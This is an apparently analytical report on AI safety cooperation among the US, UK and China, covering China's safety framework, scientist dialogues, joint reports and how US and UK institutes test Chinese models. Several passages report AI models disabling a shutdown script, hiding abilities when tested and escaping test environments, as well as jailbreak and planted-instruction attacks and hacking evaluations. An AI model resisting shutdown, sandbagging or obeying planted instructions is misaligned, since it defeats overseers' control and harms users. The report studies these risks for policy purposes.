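Amodei's essay gave them some grounds for suspicion. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, but he also wanted to block chip sales to China and restrict distillation. Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that when a safety proposal is also meant to preserve the American lead, Beijing will probably judge it both as a safety measure and as an attempt to keep that lead. But the suspicion doesn't settle the safety question, because an evaluator inside a company could discover a dangerous capability regardless of the chief executive's views on chip sales.

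China's official list of AI risks includes its complaint about chips. In its section on supply chains, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that "individual countries" use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. American officials regard those same controls as a safety measure. If the two governments used the Chinese list as an agenda, they would have to discuss chip export controls as well as runaway agents.

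Xi made a broader version of the argument in Shanghai in July, urging countries to oppose both "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and putting their own security above that of others, according to AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). China's own secrecy and data laws weaken this appeal because they also define national security broadly.

### The United Nations and equal terms

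In September, the Foreign Ministry defended its preference for UN leadership by arguing that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone (PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Shortly before Xi's Shanghai speech, 29 countries, including Russia and Pakistan, signed an agreement with China to establish it.

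China's preference for UN leadership hasn't stopped it from dealing directly with the United States or the UK. CnAISDA was designed to work with foreign institutes without going through the UN. Analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, argue that only China and the United States can move the world towards effective rules. The preference for UN leadership therefore seems more likely to obstruct a treaty than a technical exchange.

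Chinese scholars care more about the terms of an exchange. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said that China and the US could discuss subjects such as incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming, but that China wouldn't accept being "folded passively" into review systems that the US had designed alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua preferred narrow work on shared risks, such as technical exchanges on evaluation, to a "sweeping cooperation framework". Both views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, which notes that such experts don't speak for the government.

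It is hard to cooperate on equal terms over access to models. Some Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system properly without using it, which is true of closed American models. Asia Society observes that this argument can sound to people in Washington like a demand for sensitive technology. American testers can download most leading Chinese models, so they rarely need to ask for anything in return.

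### What Chinese researchers may share

China also restricts its own AI specialists. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. They reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them as a bargaining chip. The report, which relied on unnamed sources, described advice rather than a legal ban, but a researcher at a state-backed laboratory would probably hesitate to ignore it.

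The legal limits are broad. A 2023 revision extended the Counter-Espionage Law to documents and data that concern "national security and interests", a phrase that leaves officials much discretion. The State Secrets Law requires people with access to secrets to get approval before they travel abroad. The Data Security Law requires a government assessment before anyone exports "important data", a category that could include data about critical infrastructure. In 2024 the CAC exempted data generated through academic cooperation if it contains neither important data nor personal information.

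Chinese researchers can share published work fairly easily under these rules. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has released SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Unpublished material is harder to share. Since 2021 China has forbidden people to give details of undisclosed software flaws to any foreigner other than the company that makes the product. If a Chinese tester saw an AI agent exploit an unknown flaw in an American program, the tester could tell the company that makes it but not UK AISI. An incident channel might need an exception to this rule, because the most useful warnings could contain these details.

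Chinese scientific bodies have also limited cooperation. The China Association for Science and Technology, an official umbrella body, joined the boycott of NeurIPS over the conference's exclusion of certain Chinese scholars. In April 2026, 16 of the association's member societies condemned "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'", according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. The Americans started this dispute, but the boycott also makes it harder for Chinese researchers who were not excluded to attend.

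### What Framework 3.0 asks of developers

TC260 published the third version of its safety framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance. The first version, from 2024, already mentioned loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about it in the second. The new version is much more specific and draws on recent incidents. TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It also warns that AI may already be starting to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control.

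A Western evaluator would recognise almost all of these concerns. But the framework covers far more than the British and American institutes do. It includes threats to ideological security and cultural diversity, and an appendix lists respect for national sovereignty and freedom from pressure to take sides among the principles of trustworthy AI, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews. TC260 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

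The framework isn't law, so ignoring it isn't an offence in itself. But in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. Chinese developers therefore have a reason to follow it. The table compares its advice with the binding rules, mainly as Zhao explains them.

| Subject | Framework 3.0 | Binding rules |
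|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers should check safety during training | Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public services, but no outside evaluator has continuing access |
| Launch | Developers should match safeguards to the level of risk | Some public services need a security assessment and must be filed |
| Agents | Each agent should have its own identity and few permissions, and ask a human before risky actions | General rules on AI services and cybersecurity; a mandatory safety standard for agents is still a draft |
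| Open-weight models | Users may remove safeguards, and developers can't update every copy | Publishing a model's parameters may not count as providing a public service |

The binding rules are thus strongest where a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. They are weaker for a model that a developer uses only inside its laboratory, where a self-improving system might first become dangerous. They also offer little control over a published model once others have copied it.

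### Does Beijing want more than a seat at the table?

Singer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. The network's design supports this conclusion, since an organisation with an English website and no testers is much better suited to attending summits than to finding out whether a Chinese model is dangerous. China's leaders were also more concerned with economic growth at the time.

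Since then, in May 2026, the CAC and two other government bodies have named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, calls these instructions rules, while a legal commentary on Mondaq calls them a policy document. China has also begun drafting the mandatory standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI believes would be the first of its kind. These steps suggest that the government's interest in AI safety is not only diplomatic, because they place demands on its own companies.

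China's top leadership also appears to have had some influence on TC260's 2026 framework. In April 2025 the Politburo called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and the framework repeats that list in a passage on preventing loss of control. Chinese official documents routinely repeat leaders' phrases, so this doesn't prove that anyone has built the systems. But it gives political cover to officials who want to build them.

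Testing remains the weak point. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in September that China still lacked regular professional tests of how well models' safeguards work (CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). CAICT runs safety assessments, but it invites companies to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The safety commitments that seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed through an industry alliance are also voluntary.

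Judging by the evidence, the Chinese government seems to take loss of control seriously but to want to address it through product rules that don't slow its developers down. Western institutes can still cooperate with China under that approach. For instance, the draft standard for agents covers a danger that CAISI and UK AISI also study, and all three countries could compare their published guidance without giving each other access to laboratories. It will be clearer whether Beijing would make a real sacrifice for safety when a Chinese frontier model fails a serious test and regulators have to decide whether to hold it back.

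## What cooperation happens outside the two-government talks?

Chinese and Western scientists discuss AI risks at unofficial meetings, write reports together and publish thousands of joint papers. Their governments also meet at AI summits and at the United Nations. Many of these contacts began before the US-China dialogue of 2026, and they involve many more technical experts. But little of the joint research is about safety, and there is no clear public evidence that the unofficial meetings have changed any government's policy.

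### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, organizes the meetings.

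There have been five so far. The table is based mainly on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" for AI development, which rule out systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators or help make weapons |
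| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety institutes, plans for emergencies, proof from developers that their systems won't cross the red lines, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Cooperation against AI systems whose aims differ from those of their developers |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to keep AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and criminals |

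The London statement is the most urgent. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested before release and, if necessary, held back. They also wanted a "legal compact" to enforce this, because they didn't think voluntary promises were enough.

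The signatories said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, but both would find the signatories' demands difficult to meet. Legally required testing would conflict with Trump's policy of voluntary testing. Delaying releases matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, so delays would particularly affect Chinese developers, who release many of them.

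### Smaller meetings in 2026

On 6 March 2026, a Safe AI Forum delegation to China visited Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where experts from CnAISDA and CAICT joined the discussion, according to I-AIIG (2026). The delegation presented research on international agreements against extreme AI risks and on ways to check that countries comply.

Four days later the delegation took part in a workshop with nearly twenty experts at Fudan University in Shanghai. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) describes sessions on domestic regulation, international agreements and future collaboration. Sabrina Shih, a visiting researcher at the Safe AI Forum, presented three approaches to verifying frontier AI between China and the US, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Neither government is known to have put verification on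 the agenda of the official dialogue. The participants reached "preliminary consensus" on next steps, but the organisers haven't published it.

In January 2026 Peking University and RUSI, the British defence think tank, held a two-day dialogue on cybersecurity, following their first in March 2025. Academics and representatives of companies such as the law firm A&O Shearman discussed ransomware and cross-border cybercrime. Peking University's *UK–China Think Tank Dialogue on Cybersecurity 2026 Was Successfully Held* (2026) doesn't mention AI among the topics, but the same specialists would be useful in discussing AI-enabled attacks.

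The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have run a more regular dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had met twelve times by 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student essay by Yaqi Li. The dialogue's most concrete product is a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side, first published in August 2024. The glossary is modest, but it could help the officials who are setting up the incident channel.

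### Did any of these meetings change policy?

In the published accounts, the only evidence that these meetings had any influence is their timing, which is weak evidence. The best evidence would be an official document that cites one of the meetings or an official who credits one with a decision, but the accounts contain neither.

CnAISDA, China's AI safety network, is the most promising case. It appeared five months after the scientists in Venice called on states to support AI safety institutes, and its members include Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. But Chinese experts were already discussing a national institute in the June before the Venice statement, so the statement may have helped the plan along but can't have started it.

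The London signatories also asked leading AI countries to share warnings of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Five months later, the US and China agreed on an incident channel, though the attack on Hugging Face in July is a more obvious reason for that agreement than the London request. Trump's executive order, about six weeks after the London meeting, kept testing voluntary, which was the opposite of what the scientists wanted.

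The British and Chinese governments set up their Cyber Dialogue in the same month as RUSI's second meeting with Peking University. The unofficial RUSI meetings may have shown officials that such talks were possible, but years of hacking disputes had already given both governments a reason to talk.

Influence may also come through people who later join a government. Jade Leung, for example, worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and at OpenAI before becoming UK AISI's chief technology officer. Li argues in China Focus that in Washington, the people who attend dialogues with China rarely mix with those who brief Congress on AI strategy. If he is right, unofficial meetings can probably influence British policy more easily than American policy.

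### Reports that Chinese and Western scientists write together

The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it could cause harm. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned it, and Bengio chairs it. Thirty countries nominated members of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng, Yao and Zhang contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

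*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had nominees from 29 countries. The UK and China backed it but the United States refused to, according to a blog post, Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). The fall from 30 countries to 29 fits this account but doesn't prove it. Russell still contributed from Berkeley, since American scientists don't need their government's endorsement to take part.

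Singapore has brought UK AISI's staff closer to Chinese testers than any official talks are known to have. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries to identify the most important research in AI safety. A committee that included Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua drafted a list, which the participants revised over several rounds into *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The *Consensus* compares some safety research to the information Boeing and Airbus share about preventing accidents, because no company or country gains when an AI system fails dangerously.

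Three UK AISI employees contributed to the document, along with researchers from the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy had been on the US Entity List for a month, but staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could still contribute because the document was meant for publication.

The second meeting, in May 2026, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This time the contributors included one person from UK AISI, two from CAICT and several from the Shanghai AI Lab. Neither edition lists anyone from the American institute. People who test models for the British government and people from a Chinese testing body have therefore worked on the same text about how to test models. But everyone took part as an individual, not on behalf of their institution, and the document contains research priorities rather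 than either body's unpublished test results.

The contributors estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They recommended that testers retrain an open model for harmful purposes before its release, because criminals could do so afterwards. They also wanted tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested and hides what it can do.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving each agent only the permissions it needs, making its identity traceable and ensuring that a human can interrupt it. Two months later, China's TC260 gave similar advice on permissions and identity in its own framework. Singapore may have influenced this advice, but limiting permissions has been a standard idea in computer security for decades, so TC260 could have reached it independently.

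China has also started its own series of reports. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published its first report on frontier AI safety, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, in November 2026. Zeng led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Most of the contributors are Chinese, but the British Standards Institution and the computer scientist Wendy Hall also took part. The report lists CAICT as a contributor, but not UK AISI or CAISI.

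The report leaves out military AI. Its most useful finding for the US-China talks is that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it reviewed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses. The review used public information up to August 2026. Most governments would therefore have trouble supplying information to an international warning channel, even if they had one.

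Many of the same people take part in these projects. All four founders of IDAIS contributed to the International AI Safety Report and joined the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore meeting. Agreement across the projects' documents is therefore weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it looks, and readers can infer little from it about the views of scientists who don't attend such meetings.

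### How much research do they publish together?

Most researchers who work with Chinese colleagues write papers with them. Times Higher Education reports that the British Council found 24 per cent of the UK's AI research collaborations were with China, up from 18 per cent in 2018. The share of all British AI research that involves Chinese co-authors is lower, because some of that research has no foreign co-authors.

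The closest American figure to the British percentage is a count, so the two can't be compared directly. Researchers in the US and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). Britain was a distant second among China's partners. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* reports that China is the strongest AI research partner of both the US and the UK. On this measure, American scientists are at least as closely tied to China as British ones.

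Very little of this work is about safety. The British and Georgetown figures cover AI in general, including subjects such as medical imaging and machine translation. Bucknall and colleagues point out that most American papers on AI safety have no foreign author. Their figures leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete.

Research on AI bias, a field related to safety, gives a rough idea of how often Western and Chinese researchers publish together. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 389 papers with American authors. Only 13 of them, about 3 per cent, also had Chinese authors, while 29 had British ones. Five papers had both British and Chinese authors. Bias is outside UK AISI's remit, so these papers contribute little to the institute's work.

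Security rules don't seem to have driven scientists out of the most sensitive fields. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of Chinese publications with foreign co-authors fell in every field from 2018 onwards. The drop was only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science and other fields with military uses, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer joint papers, because China's domestic output grew much faster.

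Wagner also found that Chinese computer scientists used fewer security-related words in their titles and abstracts, while such words became more common worldwide. She thinks researchers adapted their language to avoid trouble. They may also have changed their subjects. If she is right, universities that screen projects by title could miss the ones they are looking for. But her paper is a draft, the language data are preliminary, and she doesn't claim to have measured the effect of any policy.

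Scientists in the two countries also depend on each other's models. Alibaba's Qwen appears in 63 papers with authors from American organisations, according to WIRED's analysis in *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*. Jeffrey Ding, who studied how the US shared nuclear locks, told WIRED that the two countries' AI ecosystems are "inextricably enmeshed".

### The institute network and the summits

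UK AISI and CAISI do their multilateral testing work in a network that China doesn't belong to. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Britain and the US as founding members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If the members agree on a common way to test AI agents, Chinese testers will have had no formal part in designing it.

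The international summits have produced statements rather than tests. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusion. Britain and the US signed it, but China didn't. At Paris in February 2025, China was among 61 signatories of the final statement, while Britain and the US refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security.

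Signing the Paris statement is a poor measure of who cares about safety. The statement bound nobody, so China gave up little by signing it, and Britain and the US continued to test models after refusing. But their refusal gave China a chance to look more cooperative than either of them at the summit where CnAISDA made its debut.

By the next summit, in Delhi in February 2026, safety had become a smaller part of the programme. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a session that AI Safety Connect held there on how countries could coordinate on safety. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance attended working group meetings and side events. The summits still bring Chinese and Western specialists to the same city, even when their governments want to discuss other things.

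### The United Nations

The UN now has two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of consultations before the meeting. Governments were the only group that put help for countries with little AI capacity first, while most others, such as companies and researchers, put safety first.

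Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. It presented its first report in Geneva but made no policy recommendations, because the chairs thought these would politicise its evidence. That may help the panel keep the trust of both Washington and Beijing, but it leaves the difficult policy choices to the two-government talks.

China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. At the Security Council in September 2025, the White House science director Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance". The US still sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. Britain's position is between the two. According to the Chinese account of their 2025 talks, Britain joined China in backing the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the UN dialogue. But Prime Minister Burnham is pursuing his own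 safety agreement through the G20.

At the Geneva meetings, CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and resources for evaluating AI models. UK AISI could contribute tests it has already published without revealing anything new. The dialogue may not last long enough to organise this work, because its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### What can outsiders do that the institutes can't?

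The Safe AI Forum could meet CnAISDA's experts in March 2026 without anyone treating the meeting as a change in American policy. If CAISI's director had gone, members of Congress would have asked why. People outside government can also discuss ideas that their governments have rejected. American and Chinese academics can design an inspection system together, and if the idea turns out to be bad, neither government has to withdraw an offer.

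Unofficial meetings can continue when official relations are poor. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue lasted through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president. Private foundations, including the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded it, so neither government could end it by cutting its budget.

But outsiders can't put their own proposals into effect. Yao and Russell signed the London statement, but their signatures don't commit Beijing or Washington to testing any models. Outsiders also work without classified information. Professors can propose a limit on how good an AI model may be at hacking, but the National Security Agency won't tell them how close the best models are to it. UK AISI's staff also know things they can't discuss at a meeting in Singapore.

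Western participants also can't be sure how freely their Chinese colleagues speak. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, and Li notes that it can be hard to tell a Chinese co-author's own opinion from the state's. This closeness also has an advantage, because a CAICT engineer who learns something useful can take it straight to officials.

Governments can still make the meetings difficult. Wagner points out that they control research most directly through visas and conditions on funding. A refused visa can keep the only person who understands a test from attending, and China has reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. Of the five IDAIS meetings, two were in Britain, two in China, one in Italy and none in the United States.

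Relying on private funding is risky. Li names only a handful of foundations that fund this work, and they can change their priorities without consulting anyone. Even when a foundation pays for the trip, a scientist who also depends on government grants may avoid meeting Chinese colleagues so as not to jeopardize the next application.

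## Why did the UK and US take different courses?

In 2026 the United States talked to China about AI at a higher level than Britain did, but as far as is known, both governments kept their testing institutes' work separate from the talks.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lead department | Foreign Office | Treasury |
| Highest level of contact | Officials in the AI dialogue; the foreign secretary in passing | Presidents |
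| Declared purpose | To compare policies and keep in touch about global rules | To exchange views on risks, compare testing methods and warn of serious incidents |
| Role of the testing institute | No known part in the talks | No known part in the talks |
| Main restraint | The need to protect secrets that American companies and allied agencies share | The fear of losing a technical lead over China |

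The last row of the table is a judgement, because neither government has stated its main reason for holding back. The UK's stated purpose comes from China's account of their 2025 dialogue, since the UK government didn't publish one. The Treasury leads for the US largely because the US-China dialogue began within the trade talks that Zhang (2026) describes in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*.

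The US has more technology to protect than Britain, yet its president made the bigger agreement with Beijing. Britain has also done no more technical work with Chinese institutes than the US has, even though it has less to protect.

### Rivalry and the American lead

American companies build the most capable models, and China is the only country close behind. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier. Rankings change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was third on one index in July but fell to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the newspaper that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

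Britain has no comparable lead. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company.

An official who believes that the US lead in AI keeps the country safe has a reason to refuse anything that might help a Chinese developer, and it is unclear how large a lead would change that. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Evaluations had shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year, but people in Washington still spoke of China catching up or winning, so Qian considers the problem more psychological than technical. If Qian is right, better test results won't make American officials much more willing to share knowledge.

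Rivalry also gives Washington a reason to talk to Beijing. American and Chinese laboratories build most of the world's strongest models, so each government has to worry about what the other country's systems might do. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation. Less than three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed on their AI dialogue. Bessent said in November that the two countries had to show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

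China probably also has more reason to negotiate with Washington than with London, because the US controls the chips that Chinese companies want and Britain can't relax those controls. So rivalry can explain why the US and Chinese presidents talk while their experts exchange almost nothing, but not why Britain is cautious. A country without a lead in AI should find joint research with China less risky, yet UK AISI still has no known project there.

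### Britain's dependence on American companies

UK AISI can do much of its most valuable work only if American companies let it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The New York Times reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

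The institute has no legal right to such access, so it depends on agreements. AISI says a new research memorandum has deepened its partnership with Google DeepMind. It also has a separate agreement with CAISI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described the approach as "working directly with developers to test leading systems" in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

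These arrangements give UK AISI a reason to avoid working closely with Chinese testers. If the institute planned a joint cyber test with the Shanghai AI Lab, Anthropic might ask whether the staff involved had used Mythos, and whether they could discuss attack methods for a week without revealing anything they had learned from it. Even without proof of a leak, the company could give the institute its next model a month later than usual, or not at all. The US government could also intervene, since it has already restricted a later version of Mythos to approved American users.

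All of this is inference. No American company or official is publicly known to have threatened UK AISI's access because of China, and no British minister has given the risk of losing access as a reason for avoiding Chinese partners.

The strongest sign that Washington might apply such pressure comes from a trade dispute. In December 2025 the White House suspended a technology agreement with Britain that covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Michael Kratsios said Britain had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before the US would resume it. Alliance News' *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal* (2025) reports that American officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods. The suspension shows that the US will use technology as leverage against an ally, but the reasons US officials gave did not concern China.

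Later events also make a general fear of American punishment a less likely explanation. Starmer visited Beijing the month after the suspension, and three months later Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Mythos. British leaders can evidently meet Xi without the institute losing its access.

Dependence is therefore a plausible reason for UK AISI to avoid exchanging unpublished tests with China, and perhaps to avoid joint research on hacking. It is a poor reason to avoid discussing published guidance with China, because doing so would not put any American secrets at risk.

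### Do budgets and mandates matter?

According to The New York Times, the British government has backed UK AISI with a total of £360 million, or about $480 million, while CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026. These figures are not directly comparable because only the American one covers a single year. A Carnegie Endowment study put UK AISI's 2025 budget at £50 million, or about $67 million at the same exchange rate, which is between six and seven times what CAISI will receive in 2026.

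UK AISI has more money than the American institute, so it can run more tests and send more people abroad. Its staff contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus, the research agenda that Chinese testers also helped to write, and nobody from the American institute did. But money is probably not the main obstacle to working with China, since UK AISI still has no Chinese partner.

The mandates differ more clearly in their instructions on China. UK AISI's mandate lists dangers without naming the countries they might come from, while CAISI's refers specifically to "adversaries" and, under the AI Action Plan, requires it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The effect is easiest to see in how each institute tests Chinese models.

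### How the two institutes test Chinese models

Neither institute needs China's consent to test an open-weight model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the test questions.

CAISI's first big report on a Chinese developer, in September 2025, was openly competitive. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Some of the results were serious regardless of how they were framed. CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.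 With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Two months later it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages and reported that its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. UK AISI's remit excludes this kind of test.

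CAISI's 2026 reports are more technical. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to hacking. Two of the benchmarks weren't public, which made it much harder for a developer to have trained a model on the answers. CAISI then combined the results using a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

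p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then looked for older American models with a similar θ. V4 Pro was close to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models only two months older. But DeepSeek selected the benchmarks it reported, while CAISI committed to its set in advance.

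UK AISI's own study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), covered only hacking. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, some suitable for a novice and others for an expert with ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. It also ran each model ten times through the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The table shows how much older the comparable American models were. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 are derived from the release dates of the models it judged similar.

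| Chinese model | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months across all fields | 5 months on short hacking tasks; worse than a 7-month-old model on the network attack |
| GLM-5.2 | About 6 months across all fields, 4 months on hacking | 4 months on short hacking tasks, just under 7 on the network attack |

UK AISI and CAISI agree closely where they measured the same thing. Both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. CAISI's estimates of the models' overall lag are longer, but they include fields that UK AISI didn't test, so they don't contradict UK AISI's estimates.

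The studies differ more in why they say the lag matters. UK AISI treats it as time for defenders to fix weaknesses using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. That lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 but had since shrunk. Attacks were also getting cheaper. One attempt to attack the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The study discusses the benefits of open models as well as their risks and never mentions China, so a Chinese official could read it without finding an accusation.

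CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 compares American and Chinese models, but it has no test of political narratives and credits the Chinese developer, Z.ai, where its model did well. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, though it never refused when CAISI had it build working attacks step by step. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did. Z.ai could use these findings to improve its safeguards, though CAISI didn't write the report for that purpose.

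Later that month the institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI had released on 16 July but whose parameters it had not yet published. On average K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so this shows only that K3 could break into small, poorly protected systems by itself. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of them.

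The assessment doesn't explain how the institutes got access to K3, only that the way it was hosted limited which tests they could run. It is the clearest evidence that the UK and US treat Chinese models as a shared problem. The two institutes also cooperated closely on it, which neither is known to have done with a Chinese testing institute.

### Leaders and domestic politics

An American president can open a dialogue with China without asking Congress, and both Biden and Trump have done so. Trump's personality therefore can't be the main reason Washington deals with Beijing at the level of national leaders. His personality better explains the timing of the new dialogue, which began in a year when he and Xi had met three times by November.

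Leaders who meet that often need results to announce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that both sides might prefer a relatively easy topic, such as farm trade, to AI and chips. He added that a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states after Republican losses in the midterm elections. A general dialogue on AI is also easy, because Trump can announce it without giving up any technology. An exchange of test questions would be harder to arrange and would win Trump few votes.

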